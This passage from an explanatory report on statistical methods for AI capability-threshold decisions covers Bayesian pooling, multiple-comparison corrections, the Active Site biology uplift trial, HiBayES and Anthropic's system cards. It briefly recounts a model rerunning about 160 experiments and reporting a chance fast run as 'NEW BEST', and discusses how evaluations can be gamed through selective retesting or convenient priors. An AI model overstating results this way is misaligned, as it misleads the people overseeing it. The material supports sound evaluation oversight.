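Regulators have asked researchers to justify the trade-off. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of draft guidance from the US drug regulator, covers borrowing from earlier trials and between groups of patients within one trial. According to Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, under the draft the FDA expects companies to state their criteria for success, justify their priors, especially when they borrow, and work out the design's error rates in advance, often by simulation. In earlier guidance, which Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues discuss, the FDA had already accepted that a looser limit on false alarms may be appropriate when a trial uses prior information.

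A developer could run the same kind of simulation before pooling its capability tests. The scenarios would have to include an AI model above one threshold and far below the other nine. If the developer drew all ten abilities from the normal prior it plans to use, such a model would almost never appear, and the simulation would make pooling look safer than it is.

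## Pooled models in published AI evaluations

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results both task by task and with a multilevel model, so the two approaches can be compared on real data.

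The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together represent the skills needed to produce a virus. Seventy-six had only the internet, and 77 also had the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The trial's main measure was the risk ratio, the success rate with language models divided by the rate without them.

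### Testing each task separately

The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with language models and five without them succeeded at all three. The p-values in the table are one-sided, so they test only whether language models help.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Risk ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
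| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 | 0.290 |

None of these results is significant at the 0.05 level. Hong and colleagues also analysed the per-protocol set, the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In this group, 79.7% of those with language models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025).

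That is significant for a single test, but there were four secondary outcomes (every task except micropipetting, which was preliminary). The result is not significant under the Bonferroni correction, which sets the threshold at 0.0125 for four tests, or under the Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg procedures.

Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. They argue that a correction would be too conservative because each task reflects a distinct skill. This reasoning is backwards, because Bonferroni is too strict only when the errors are correlated, and distinct skills should make that less likely. The errors in this trial probably were somewhat correlated, since the same people attempted all the tasks. If chance put more able people in one group, that group would tend to do better at everything. But even an error correlation of 0.5 between every pair of tasks would raise the significance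 threshold only to about 0.015.

Cell culture stands out in this trial because it had the lowest p-value of the four, and it had a second chance to reach significance in the per-protocol analysis. Both facts weaken the better defence, that someone who cares only about cell culture has only one test to consider.

Whether the trial's speed results are significant after a Bonferroni correction can depend on which tests count as one set. A test of whether people with language models completed cell culture sooner gave a p-value of 0.012. This is just below the Bonferroni limit of 0.0125 for four tasks but above the limit of 0.01 for five, and the trial also used this test on a fifth task, micropipetting. A different test of the same cell culture speed data gave a p-value of 0.02, which is above both limits.

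A correction would also have made it even harder to detect a real effect. Active Site planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would complete the core tasks. Actual success rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### What Active Site's pooled analysis added

To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a multilevel model. In outline, the log-odds that participant i succeeds at task j are

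a_j + b_j · x_i + u_i

where a_j reflects how easy the task is, u_i is the participant's skill, and x_i is 1 for people with language models and 0 for everyone else. The effect of language models on task j is b_j, and the analysis partially pools the five effects. The term for skill is needed because five results from one person are not independent.

Hong and colleagues used cross-validation to compare this statistical model with three alternatives. Each model predicted every result from the other results, and its score was the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what happened. A score closer to zero is better.

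| Statistical model | Score | Effective number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Skill term, pooled tasks | −309.0 | 94.4 |
| Skill term, separate tasks | −310.8 | 97.9 |
| No skill term, pooled tasks | −362.7 | 7.2 |
| No skill term, separate tasks | −364.9 | 10.0 |

Adding the skill term improved the score by about 54 points, but pooling the tasks improved it by only about 2. The evidence for pooling is therefore weak, although these scores don't count against it.

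The effective number of parameters roughly measures how much pooling took place. Without the skill term, the separate analysis has ten parameters, an easiness and an effect for each of the five tasks. Pooling reduces this to 7.2. Complete pooling would replace the five effects with one, removing four parameters, so if nearly all of the reduction comes from the effects, the pooling index used by Ogle and colleagues is 2.8/4 = 0.7. That is substantial pooling, slightly above the 0.65 they suggest for controlling false alarms, though their guide is for differences between groups.

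For the three core tasks together, the pooled risk ratio was 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that language models helped. The trial's direct estimate for the same outcome was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On a logarithmic scale, the pooled interval is about half as wide. Narrowing the interval that much without pooling would normally take nearly four times as many participants.

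The estimate moved from below 1 to above it because the statistical model uses much more of the data. Only nine people completed all three core tasks, but there were 144 successes on the individual tasks, and people with language models did better on two of the three.

Some of this gain in precision may be false. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so an advantage in cell culture also gives more people a chance at virus production. If everyone who succeeded at virus production had also completed cell culture, then among those who completed cell culture, 14 of 53 succeeded at virus production with language models and 9 of 42 without, a risk ratio of 1.23 instead of 1.54. A statistical model that treats the two results as independent given the participant's skill partly counts the same advantage twice.

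Hong and colleagues also used the pooled results to predict the effect on a new task of the same kind, which separate tests can't do. The predicted risk ratio was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of being above 1. This suggests that the language models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, though it doesn't establish that they helped at all. It also suggests that they are unlikely to have raised novices' success rate on a typical task more than about two- or threefold.

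### Why the pooled result is tentative

The pooled analysis was post hoc. Active Site registered its plan for the separate tests before learning which participants were in which group, but chose the multilevel model later, after low success rates had weakened those tests. The alternative statistical models gave broadly similar overall effects but disagreed on individual tasks, so the pooled analysis doesn't settle whether language models helped with cell culture in particular.

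Five tasks also give little information about the between-task spread. If we treat the five results as independent, the most likely spread is zero, as it was for the eight schools. But a spread of 0.5 on the log-odds scale is 37% as likely as zero. With that spread and an average odds ratio of 1.4, language models could halve the odds of success on some tasks and nearly quadruple them on others. The predicted range for a new task therefore depends heavily on the prior for the spread.

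The predicted risk ratio also depends on the new task's difficulty. An odds ratio of 1.4 would raise a success rate from 78% to 83%, a risk ratio of only 1.07, but it would raise one from 6.6% to 9%, a risk ratio of 1.36. A "typical" task is hard to define when the success rates of the five tested tasks vary this much.

Hong and colleagues used weak priors, which was probably wise. In a companion study, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the other group would complete the core tasks. An analyst who built a prior from these forecasts would have started with a risk ratio of 2.25, near the top of the interval from the pooled analysis.

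Another analysis in the same paper divided four of the tasks into steps and estimated, separately for each task and without pooling, whether people with language models got further. The probability that they did ranged from 81% to 96%. Using every step makes better use of the data than counting only final successes, but four separate analyses lack the protection against chance findings that Gelman and colleagues attribute to partial pooling. The highest of the four probabilities is therefore probably somewhat too high.

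The trial also provides little evidence about current risks, because the language models are now more than a year old and the participants often struggled to get useful answers from them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### The UK AI Security Institute's framework

Active Site turned to pooling because its analysis had too little data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators use pooling routinely. HiBayES is a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, with free software, for fitting multilevel Bayesian models to AI evaluation results.

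Its basic design for question-and-answer tests uses the pass-or-fail model described earlier and pools benchmarks within domains, domains within AI models, and AI models around an overall mean.

In one example, Luettgau and colleagues analysed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated ability was 47% in coding (95% credible interval: 44% to 49%) and 84% in reasoning (83% to 85%). Averaging all the answers would give about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. HiBayES placed the overall ability midway between the two domains and gave it a much wider interval. This estimate is more sensible if the aim is to generalise to other domains, though two domains provide little information about how far a third might differ.

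Luettgau and colleagues also say that conventional standard errors make the estimates for each domain look too certain. But they compare a range of plus or minus one standard error with a 95% interval, which would be about twice as wide anyway. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals for these scores would be about 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, almost the same as theirs.

A second example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. In separate t-tests, GPT-4o scored significantly higher on two of them. On a test of data-science code, the multilevel model gave intervals of 34% to 40% for Claude and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o. On a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the intervals were 75% to 78% for Claude and 80% to 83% for GPT-4o. The multilevel analysis led to the same conclusions as the t-tests, and both significant t-test results would also have passed a Bonferroni correction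 for four tests. Each of these two benchmarks had at least 1,000 questions, so there was little noise for pooling to remove.

### Agents and repeated attempts

The third example is closer to a test of dangerous capabilities. Luettgau and colleagues tested four AI models on GAIA, a set of 165 AI-agent tasks at three levels of difficulty, with about ten attempts per task. They varied how much reasoning two of the models (o1 and o3-mini) did before answering.

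On most tasks, the AI model either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. An ordinary binomial distribution fits such results badly because it assumes that all attempts with the same predicted success rate are equally likely to succeed. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial distribution, in which each task has its own success rate. These rates follow a beta distribution with parameters pφ and (1 − p)φ, where p is the average rate. A small φ puts most of the rates near 0 or 1.

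This choice affects how much evidence repeated attempts provide. For n attempts at one task, the variance of the number of successes is

1 + (n − 1)/(φ + 1)

times the binomial variance. With ten attempts and φ = 1, the variance is 5.5 times as large, so the ten attempts are worth fewer than two attempts at separate tasks. An evaluator who treats all ten as independent would be far too confident. This applies to any hacking test that repeats a few difficult attacks many times.

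Luettgau and colleagues compared statistical models using WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data. A beta-binomial model that included reasoning effort did better than two binomial models, one with reasoning effort and one without. This is good evidence for the beta-binomial distribution. Luettgau and colleagues also treat it as evidence that reasoning effort matters, but the best model and the one without reasoning effort also use different distributions. A fair test would compare models that differ only in whether they include reasoning effort.

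The estimates themselves give better evidence about the effect of reasoning. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and it helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones. The other two AI models ran at only one level of reasoning effort, so their near-zero estimated effects reflect little more than the prior.

### Few data points and many comparisons

Luettgau and colleagues say that HiBayES gives reliable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, when t-tests become unreliable. That would be useful for expensive agent tests, but their examples do not demonstrate it. The two question-and-answer examples had thousands of answers, and the agent example had 11,650 attempts in total, though only ten per task. None of the examples had a known true ability to check the estimates against.

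With little data, the priors would matter much more. In the question-and-answer examples, the spread between domains has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 logits, or about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Luettgau and colleagues describe their priors as mildly informative, but Claude's coding and reasoning abilities differed by almost 1.8 logits. Thousands of answers could override the prior, but with the same scores on only 20 questions per domain, the estimates would be roughly 61% for coding and 62% for reasoning, instead of 47% and 84%. An evaluator looking for one exceptional ability would need a much wider prior.

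HiBayES showed no benefit in one simulation by other researchers. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* simulated four benchmarks with between 100 and 1,000 questions each. HiBayES estimated the overall success rate with an error of 1.28 percentage points, compared with 1.27 for an analysis with no pooling. This is not surprising, since pooling mainly improves estimates for individual benchmarks, especially short ones.

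Luettgau and colleagues say that multiple comparisons need no adjustment because one statistical model estimates everything at once. The UK AI Security Institute likewise says in its *HiBayES* summary that the framework can handle more AI models or benchmarks without statistical adjustments. But Gelman and colleagues argue that the protection against chance findings comes from shrinkage. Shrinkage was slight in the question-and-answer examples because there was so much data.

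The agent example may not pool the effects of reasoning. As written in the paper, the equations give each combination of AI model and difficulty its own average effect with a fixed prior, so the twelve effects are not pulled toward a common average. Finding no effect in eleven combinations would not make an effect in the twelfth less believable.

In their framework, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two AI models differ only if their 95% intervals do not overlap, which makes false alarms less likely. If the intervals are equally wide and the errors independent, the difference must be at least 2.77 times its standard error, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.006. This threshold is nearly as strict as a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons.

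The rule is also unsafe when one interval lies entirely inside the other. Luettgau and colleagues then conclude that the AI models perform equally well, but an interval can be wide because there is little data. In the earlier example of a hacking test with 22 targets, Astra's interval ran from 27% to 65%. Under this rule, Astra would be equivalent both to an AI model known to score between 30% and 32% and to one known to score between 60% and 62%. To show that two abilities are similar, an evaluator should calculate the probability that they differ by less than some stated amount.

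### Borrowing strength across 56 subjects

HiBayES assumes that true abilities follow normal distributions. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this assumption. It estimates a separate ability for every AI model in every subject, along with one general ability, and adds a penalty when the AI models' rankings differ between subjects.

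The penalty for each subject is √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between abilities in that subject and general ability. A setting called λ determines the weight of the penalties. Like the between-test spread in a multilevel model, it controls the amount of pooling, which ranges from none when λ is zero to complete when λ is infinite. Xie and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation. The method is not Bayesian, so it provides estimates but no probability that an ability exceeds a threshold.

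The penalty resembles a heavy-tailed prior, because it levels off as a subject moves far from general ability. This protects a subject in which the whole ranking is unusual, but it offers less protection to a single AI model that is exceptional in one subject, because one model among thousands hardly affects the correlation.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 100 AI models and 18 subjects of 50 to 100 questions each. At all five levels of difference between subjects, it estimated abilities in individual subjects substantially more accurately than no pooling did. It was about as accurate as complete pooling when the subjects were similar, and substantially more accurate when they differed more. The choice of method made little difference to the estimates of general ability.

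They then applied it to 4,272 AI models that had answered 13,232 questions in 56 subjects from the MMLU exam. In most subjects, the models ranked in almost the same order as they did on general ability, but in some they did not. For college mathematics, the rank correlation with general ability was only 0.44. Complete pooling would have moved 271 models down by more than 1,000 places, largely because they did well on questions that a single common ranking could not account for.

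Three of the subjects are loosely related to the domains in capability thresholds. The rank correlation with general ability was 0.98 for both virology and computer security, and 0.85 for machine learning. This is some evidence that a shared prior could help with tests of factual knowledge in hacking and biology. It is much weaker evidence about agent tests, because answering an exam question about computer security is very different from breaking into a computer. The penalty also pushes these correlations up.

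The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. About 98% of the AI models were adapted by community developers from a small number of originals, so they probably share many strengths and weaknesses. People had already raised suspicions about some of the highest-ranked models on the leaderboard's discussion page, and Xie and colleagues set aside the possibility that these models had been trained on the exam questions. Pooling can't correct for this kind of error. If an AI model has memorised questions in many subjects, each inflated score counts as evidence for the others, so the pooled estimate is too high but appears more certain.

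## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

A pooled analysis gives the probability that a model is above each threshold, but the developer still has to decide whether to apply the safeguards. That decision also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### A rule based on costs

Let p be the posterior probability that the model has crossed a threshold. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, each measured against the right decision. Declaring a crossing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not declaring one has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Declaring is cheaper when

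p > C_false/(C_false + C_miss).

If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%.

In the running example, with a flat prior and a standard error of 5 points, a score of 43.6% gives a 10% probability that the threshold has been crossed. All ten invented scores are higher than 43.6%, including the 46% on AI research C. The Bonferroni correction would require a score of 62.9% on the same tests to conclude that the threshold has been crossed.

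The rule also shows how a classical test implicitly weighs false alarms against misses. With a flat prior, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a 95% probability of a crossing, which is the right cut-off only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. The Bonferroni correction for ten tests raises this ratio to 199. Greenland and Hofman recommend working out this implicit weighting as well as the implicit prior. Greenland (2021), in *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking*, calls simple Bonferroni adjustments "null-biased". For a capability threshold, this means the adjustments favour the hypothesis that the model is below the threshold.

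The rule can be applied even if nobody can put a figure on the harm of missing a dangerous capability. It requires only an estimate, often a rough one, of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If p is 4%, safeguards are worthwhile when a miss is more than 96/4 = 24 times as bad as a false alarm. People who disagree about the exact ratio may still agree on whether it is above 24.

The developer can also run more tests. Greenland and Hofman point out that calling for more research is itself a decision, because it assumes the information will be worth the resources spent on it. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1, a miss a loss of 9, and a further test that would settle the matter a loss of 0.3. Testing then has the lowest expected loss whenever p, the probability that the threshold has been crossed, is between 0.3/9 = 3.3% and 1 − 0.3 = 70%. Real tests leave some doubt, which narrows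 this range.

### When the number of thresholds matters

With several thresholds, if the total loss is the sum of the losses for each threshold, the developer minimises the expected total by applying the rule to each threshold separately, however many tests there are. This holds even when the abilities are correlated, because the expected total is still the sum of the expected losses. The other tests affect a decision only by changing p through pooling.

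The number of thresholds does matter if any crossing leads to the same action, such as delaying the release. Suppose the delay is a mistake only if the model has crossed no threshold, and releasing the model is equally harmful whether it has crossed one or several. The rule then applies to the probability of at least one crossing, which depends on the joint posterior. The table shows three thresholds, each with a 10% probability of being crossed, assuming a normal posterior.

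| Correlation in the joint posterior | At least one crossed | All three crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If releasing wrongly is four times as bad as delaying wrongly, the developer should delay when the probability that at least one threshold has been crossed is above 20%. That means delaying in the first two cases and releasing in the third, although each individual threshold is equally likely to have been crossed in all three. Adding thresholds can only raise the probability of at least one crossing, which makes a delay more likely, whereas a Bonferroni correction makes any given result less likely to count as significant.

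If the harm instead grows with each missed crossing, the decision depends on the expected number of crossings. That number is 0.3 in every row, so the correlation does not affect the decision.

The correlation in the table describes the uncertainty that remains after testing. It is usually weaker than the correlation between abilities across models, because each test narrows down the ability it measures. In the earlier example of hacking and biology, a prior correlation of 0.7 becomes a posterior correlation of 0.33. Errors shared between the tests can raise it again. In practice, the software draws thousands of possible sets of abilities from the joint posterior, and the tester counts how many include a threshold crossing.

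### Claims about one, any and all thresholds

Rubin (2024) draws a similar distinction in classical statistics. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* argues that researchers often correct for a claim they never make. In Rubin's example, a researcher tests whether men and women differ in their attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics. A claim that they differ on at least one subject needs a correction, because any of the three tests could produce a false alarm. If the researcher instead makes a separate claim about each subject, each claim has a 5% chance of a false alarm, however many other subjects the study includes.

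Applied to the ten invented capability results, this gives three standards:

| Claim | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model has crossed this threshold | This test's p-value is at most 0.05 | True for five tests |
| The model has crossed at least one threshold | The smallest p-value is at most 0.005 | Yes (0.0013) |
| The model has crossed every threshold | The largest p-value is at most 0.05 | No (0.79) |

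The claim that all ten abilities are above their thresholds needs no multiple-comparison correction. If any ability is below its threshold, its test has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all ten tests pass is also at most 5%.

If a developer adds hacking safeguards when a model crosses the hacking threshold and biology safeguards when it crosses the biology threshold, it is making a separate claim about each domain, so by Rubin's argument it needs no family-wise guarantee. But if it delays a release whenever any test result passes its threshold, it is acting on the claim that at least one threshold has been crossed, even if its report lists the domains separately.

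The family-wise error rate is irrelevant to how far anyone should trust each separate claim, but Rubin goes too far in considering it irrelevant to such claims altogether. A regulator who acts on the whole list may reasonably want to limit the chance that it contains any error. Bonferroni's guarantee also covers named results, although Rubin says that a corrected test of the joint claim doesn't justify naming the subject that differs. A researcher who corrects and then names biology is therefore making a valid claim, though the correction is stricter than necessary.

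### Reversing the null hypothesis

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but increases misses, so it is the wrong choice if misses are more dangerous. R&D World's *Drug Safety, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration and Statistical Data Mining* explains that the FDA accepts uncorrected tests at the 5% level as a conservative approach to side effects, even though a safety analysis may involve hundreds or thousands of tests, because it wants to find potential problems. For a drug's benefits, by contrast, companies must plan secondary comparisons in advance.

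A regulator could go further and require the developer to show that the model has not crossed the threshold. The null hypothesis is then that the model's ability is at or above the threshold, and a Type 1 error is clearing a model that has crossed it. In the running example, the developer would need a score of 41.8% or lower to clear the model on one test at the 0.05 level. None of the ten invented results is that low.

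To release the model without extra safeguards, the developer has to show that it is below the threshold on every test. This is a claim about all ten tests together, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If the model has crossed any threshold, its chance of passing all ten tests is at most 5%. However, this rule produces many false alarms. A model with a true ability of 40% on every test has a 64% chance of passing each one, but only about a 1% chance of passing all ten. To pass all ten 95% of the time, its ability would have to be about 29% on each.

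A correction makes sense under the reversed null if the developer removes safeguards domain by domain. If all ten abilities are just above their thresholds, uncorrected tests have a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. Bonferroni would lower the score required to clear a domain to 37.1%, which in this case protects against misses.

The cost rule doesn't depend on which hypothesis is called the null. A developer with a 10% cut-off applies safeguards only when the probability that the threshold has been crossed is above 10%, whoever has the burden of proof. But someone still has to choose the prior, and a burden of proof can stop the developer from choosing a convenient one.

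### Pooling in drug safety monitoring

Drug trials record dozens of kinds of adverse event (medical problems that occur during treatment), and most are unrelated to the drug. In 2004, Scott Berry and Don Berry proposed a model with three levels, which are patients, adverse events, and body systems such as the skin or the digestive system. The drug's effects on adverse events within a body system share a distribution, and the body systems' average effects share another. The model also gives each effect some probability of being exactly zero and estimates that probability separately for each body system.

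Grieve's *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance* gives results for a trial of a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. The control group received the chickenpox vaccine later. The trial recorded 40 kinds of adverse event in eight body systems. The last two columns give the probability that the combined vaccine raised the rate of each kind of event, first under a model that excludes an effect of exactly zero and then under one that allows it.

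| Adverse event | Combined (of 148) | Control (of 132) | p-value | Pooled, no zero | Pooled, zero allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritability | 75 | 43 | 0.0025 | 99.9% | 98% |
| Rash | 13 | 3 | 0.021 | 99.7% | 58% |
| Diarrhoea | 24 | 10 | 0.029 | 99% | 52% |
| Measles-like rash | 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 98% | 33% |
| Fatigue | 57 | 40 | 0.17 | 96% | 44% |
| Insomnia | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 80% | 24% |

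Four events are significant without a correction. None is significant with Benjamini–Hochberg or with Bonferroni, whose threshold for 40 tests is 0.00125. The version of the model that allows effects of zero gives strong evidence only for irritability. It gives less weight to the rash because most of the other skin problems showed little difference between the groups.

How many events a safety board should investigate depends on the consequences of missing a real effect and of investigating a false one. When the model allows effects of exactly zero, one event has a probability of an effect above 95%, three are above 50%, and sixteen are above 10%. Insomnia is among the sixteen, although it was about equally rare in both groups. Its 24% probability comes from the prior and from the results for irritability, which belongs to the same body system. The prior matters more when the cut-off is low,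 because the prior alone can then put a weakly tested event or capability above the cut-off.

In *A Comparison of Some Methods for Detection of Safety Signals*, Carragher (2015) tested both versions on 500 simulated trials with 450 patients per group. The version without zero effects follows *Bayesian hierarchical modeling for detecting safety signals in clinical trials*, by Xia, Ma and Carlin. Nine of the 45 kinds of adverse event were truly more common with treatment. Carragher flagged an event when its posterior probability reached 95%. The last two columns below apply two cost ratios to his counts.

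| Method | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 9 false alarms | Total cost if a false alarm costs 9 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 682 | 126 | 1,816 | 6,264 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 114 | 478 | 4,416 | 1,504 |
| Bonferroni | 12 | 1,242 | 11,190 | 1,350 |
| Pooled, zero allowed | 9 | 197 | 1,782 | 278 |
| Pooled, no zero | 582 | 8 | 654 | 5,246 |

Pooling that allows effects to be zero produced fewer false alarms and fewer misses than Bonferroni. When misses are weighted more heavily than false alarms, though, Bonferroni's weighted error was about six times that of no correction, and the pooled version with many false alarms had the lowest. Carragher notes that the 95% cut-off was arbitrary. If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off that minimizes expected weighted error is 10%, so both pooled versions could do better than the fourth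 column shows.

The simulation also favoured pooling because seven of the nine real effects made up one entire body system. The methods differed less when Carragher simulated the events independently. When the pooling model didn't allow for an effect of exactly zero, it produced almost as many false alarms as no correction. Capability scores have no natural equivalent of a zero effect, so developers can't simply copy the version that allows for one.

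### Anthropic's use of a capabilities index

Anthropic combines many tests into one number when it evaluates AI research ability. Its policy sets a threshold at roughly the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for signs of this speedup with its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It fitted one straight line to the scores of its leading models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one.

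Three choices of breakpoint gave ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. Progress had sped up, but whether the pace had at least doubled depended on the breakpoint. Anthropic reported the full range, which is better than picking one result. It also repeated the analysis as of each past release date to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend.

The index's error bars are probably too narrow. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these samples overlap heavily, so the refits vary too little. For a simple average, this method gives a spread half as large as the standard error, and the index should behave similarly.

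Anthropic uses the index to rule out a crossing, because AI cannot have accelerated progress if overall progress has not accelerated. Progress had accelerated, so Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved to find the cause, and attributed the gains it could identify to human work. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average, but Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. It also noted that the index measures the effect of earlier models, not what Mythos Preview would contribute to later ones.

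Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold mainly because, in its staff's experience, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software.

Anthropic gave no probability that the model had crossed the threshold and did not say how bad each of the two errors would be relative to the other. It did say that it was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. If the decision rule weighs how bad each error would be, lower confidence can change the decision even when the best guess stays the same. For example, if the probability that the model had crossed the threshold rose from 3% to 12%, a developer with a 10% cut-off would have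 to apply the safeguards while still believing that the model was probably below the threshold.

For biological weapons, Anthropic's reasoning was closer to the cost rule. The company found it hard to tell with confidence whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training to make known weapons, but applied strong safeguards anyway. It already had most of these safeguards, so a false alarm would add fairly little burden.

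On one virology task in the biology tests, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80, and the previous model had scored 0.79. Multiple-comparison corrections are meant for close results like this, but Anthropic's account of its biology and AI research tests describes none. The company reports the highest score from several snapshots of the model taken during training. If four snapshots were equally able and each score had an independent error of 5 points, the highest would be about 5 points too high on average. That bias is a serious problem if the aim is to show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it adds a margin of safety if the aim is to show that it has not.

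Anthropic's later evaluations have relied on judgment, as OpenAI's did for GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was below the AI research threshold because the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, still uses the index. It also reports that, on a test of running influence campaigns, Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people. Both criticisms are fair, but Anthropic must have known about the simulated people before it ran the test. A rule fixed in advance would have determined how to interpret such a score.

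Outside evaluators use verbal judgments too. The research organisation METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. "Unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, on opposite sides of a 10% cut-off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, strongly disputes Anthropic's own conclusion about this model and AI research.

### Checking every release

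Frequent releases create another multiple-comparisons problem. If a developer tests twelve releases in a year and each is just below a threshold, independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A Bonferroni correction would test each release at the 0.05/12 level, which would make a crossing harder to detect just because the developer releases models often.

A Bayesian analysis can instead use the estimate for each release to set the prior for the next. Suppose the estimate for the last release was 42% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the developer expects the new one to gain 4 points, with a standard deviation of 3. The prior for the new release then has a mean of 46% and a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, which gives a 21% probability that it is above a 50% threshold. If the new release scores 46% with a standard error of 5 points,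 that probability falls to 13%. A developer that applies the safeguards whenever the probability exceeds 10% would still apply them, even though the prior mean and the score are both below the threshold.

Under the cost rule, risk also adds up across releases. If each of twelve releases has a 9% probability of having crossed the threshold, a developer with a 10% cut-off releases them all without extra safeguards, and the expected number of misses is 1.08. A regulator concerned about the total for a year would need a stricter rule.

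Repeated testing of a single release can also mislead. The system card for Mythos Preview gives an example in which the model itself was the researcher. After optimising a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, many with identical code, and recorded an unusually fast run as "NEW BEST". That run was about two standard deviations faster than the typical time, and one would expect three or four such results by chance in 160 runs.

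A developer could do the same in the other direction by retesting until a score falls below the threshold. If a model's true ability is 55% and the developer runs five separate tests with a standard error of 5 points each, the lowest score will average 49.2%. Bayesian analysis does not protect against this if the developer reports only that score. With all five results, the estimate would average 55%, with a standard error of 2.2 points.

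A developer that includes every result can still gain by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose it uses a flat prior and clears a model once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold falls below 10%. A model exactly at the threshold has a 10% chance of being cleared if the developer checks only after 100 tasks, and a 15% chance if it checks again after 200. If the prior is right, at most 10% of cleared models will have crossed the threshold, however often the developer checks. The 15% figure is more useful to a regulator who doubts the prior.

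### When the developer chooses the prior

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose a prior that makes a crossing look unlikely. The table shows how much the choice of prior could matter for Hacking C in the running example, where the score was 58.5% and the threshold was 50%. The last column shows how often a developer with a 10% cut-off would miss a crossing if the model's true ability were 55%.

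| Prior | Probability of a crossing | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 96% | 1.1% |
| Centred on 45%, sd 10 | 90% | 1.5% |
| Centred on 40%, sd 5 | 42% | 21% |
| Centred on 35%, sd 3 | 0.03% | almost 100% |

One remedy is to register the prior before testing, which stops the developer from fitting it to the results but not from choosing a favourable one at the start. Calculating the prior from past models' results with a fixed formula leaves less room for this, although the prior may then be wrong for a model with unusual training. An outside body could also set the prior, if it is independent enough. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 without pay, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

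Another remedy is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different priors. In this example, the first three priors all lead to the same decision with a 10% cut-off. The analysis can also find which priors would reverse the decision. A prior with a standard deviation of 5 points would do so only if the developer had expected an ability of 32% or lower, and the developer could then be asked to defend that expectation.

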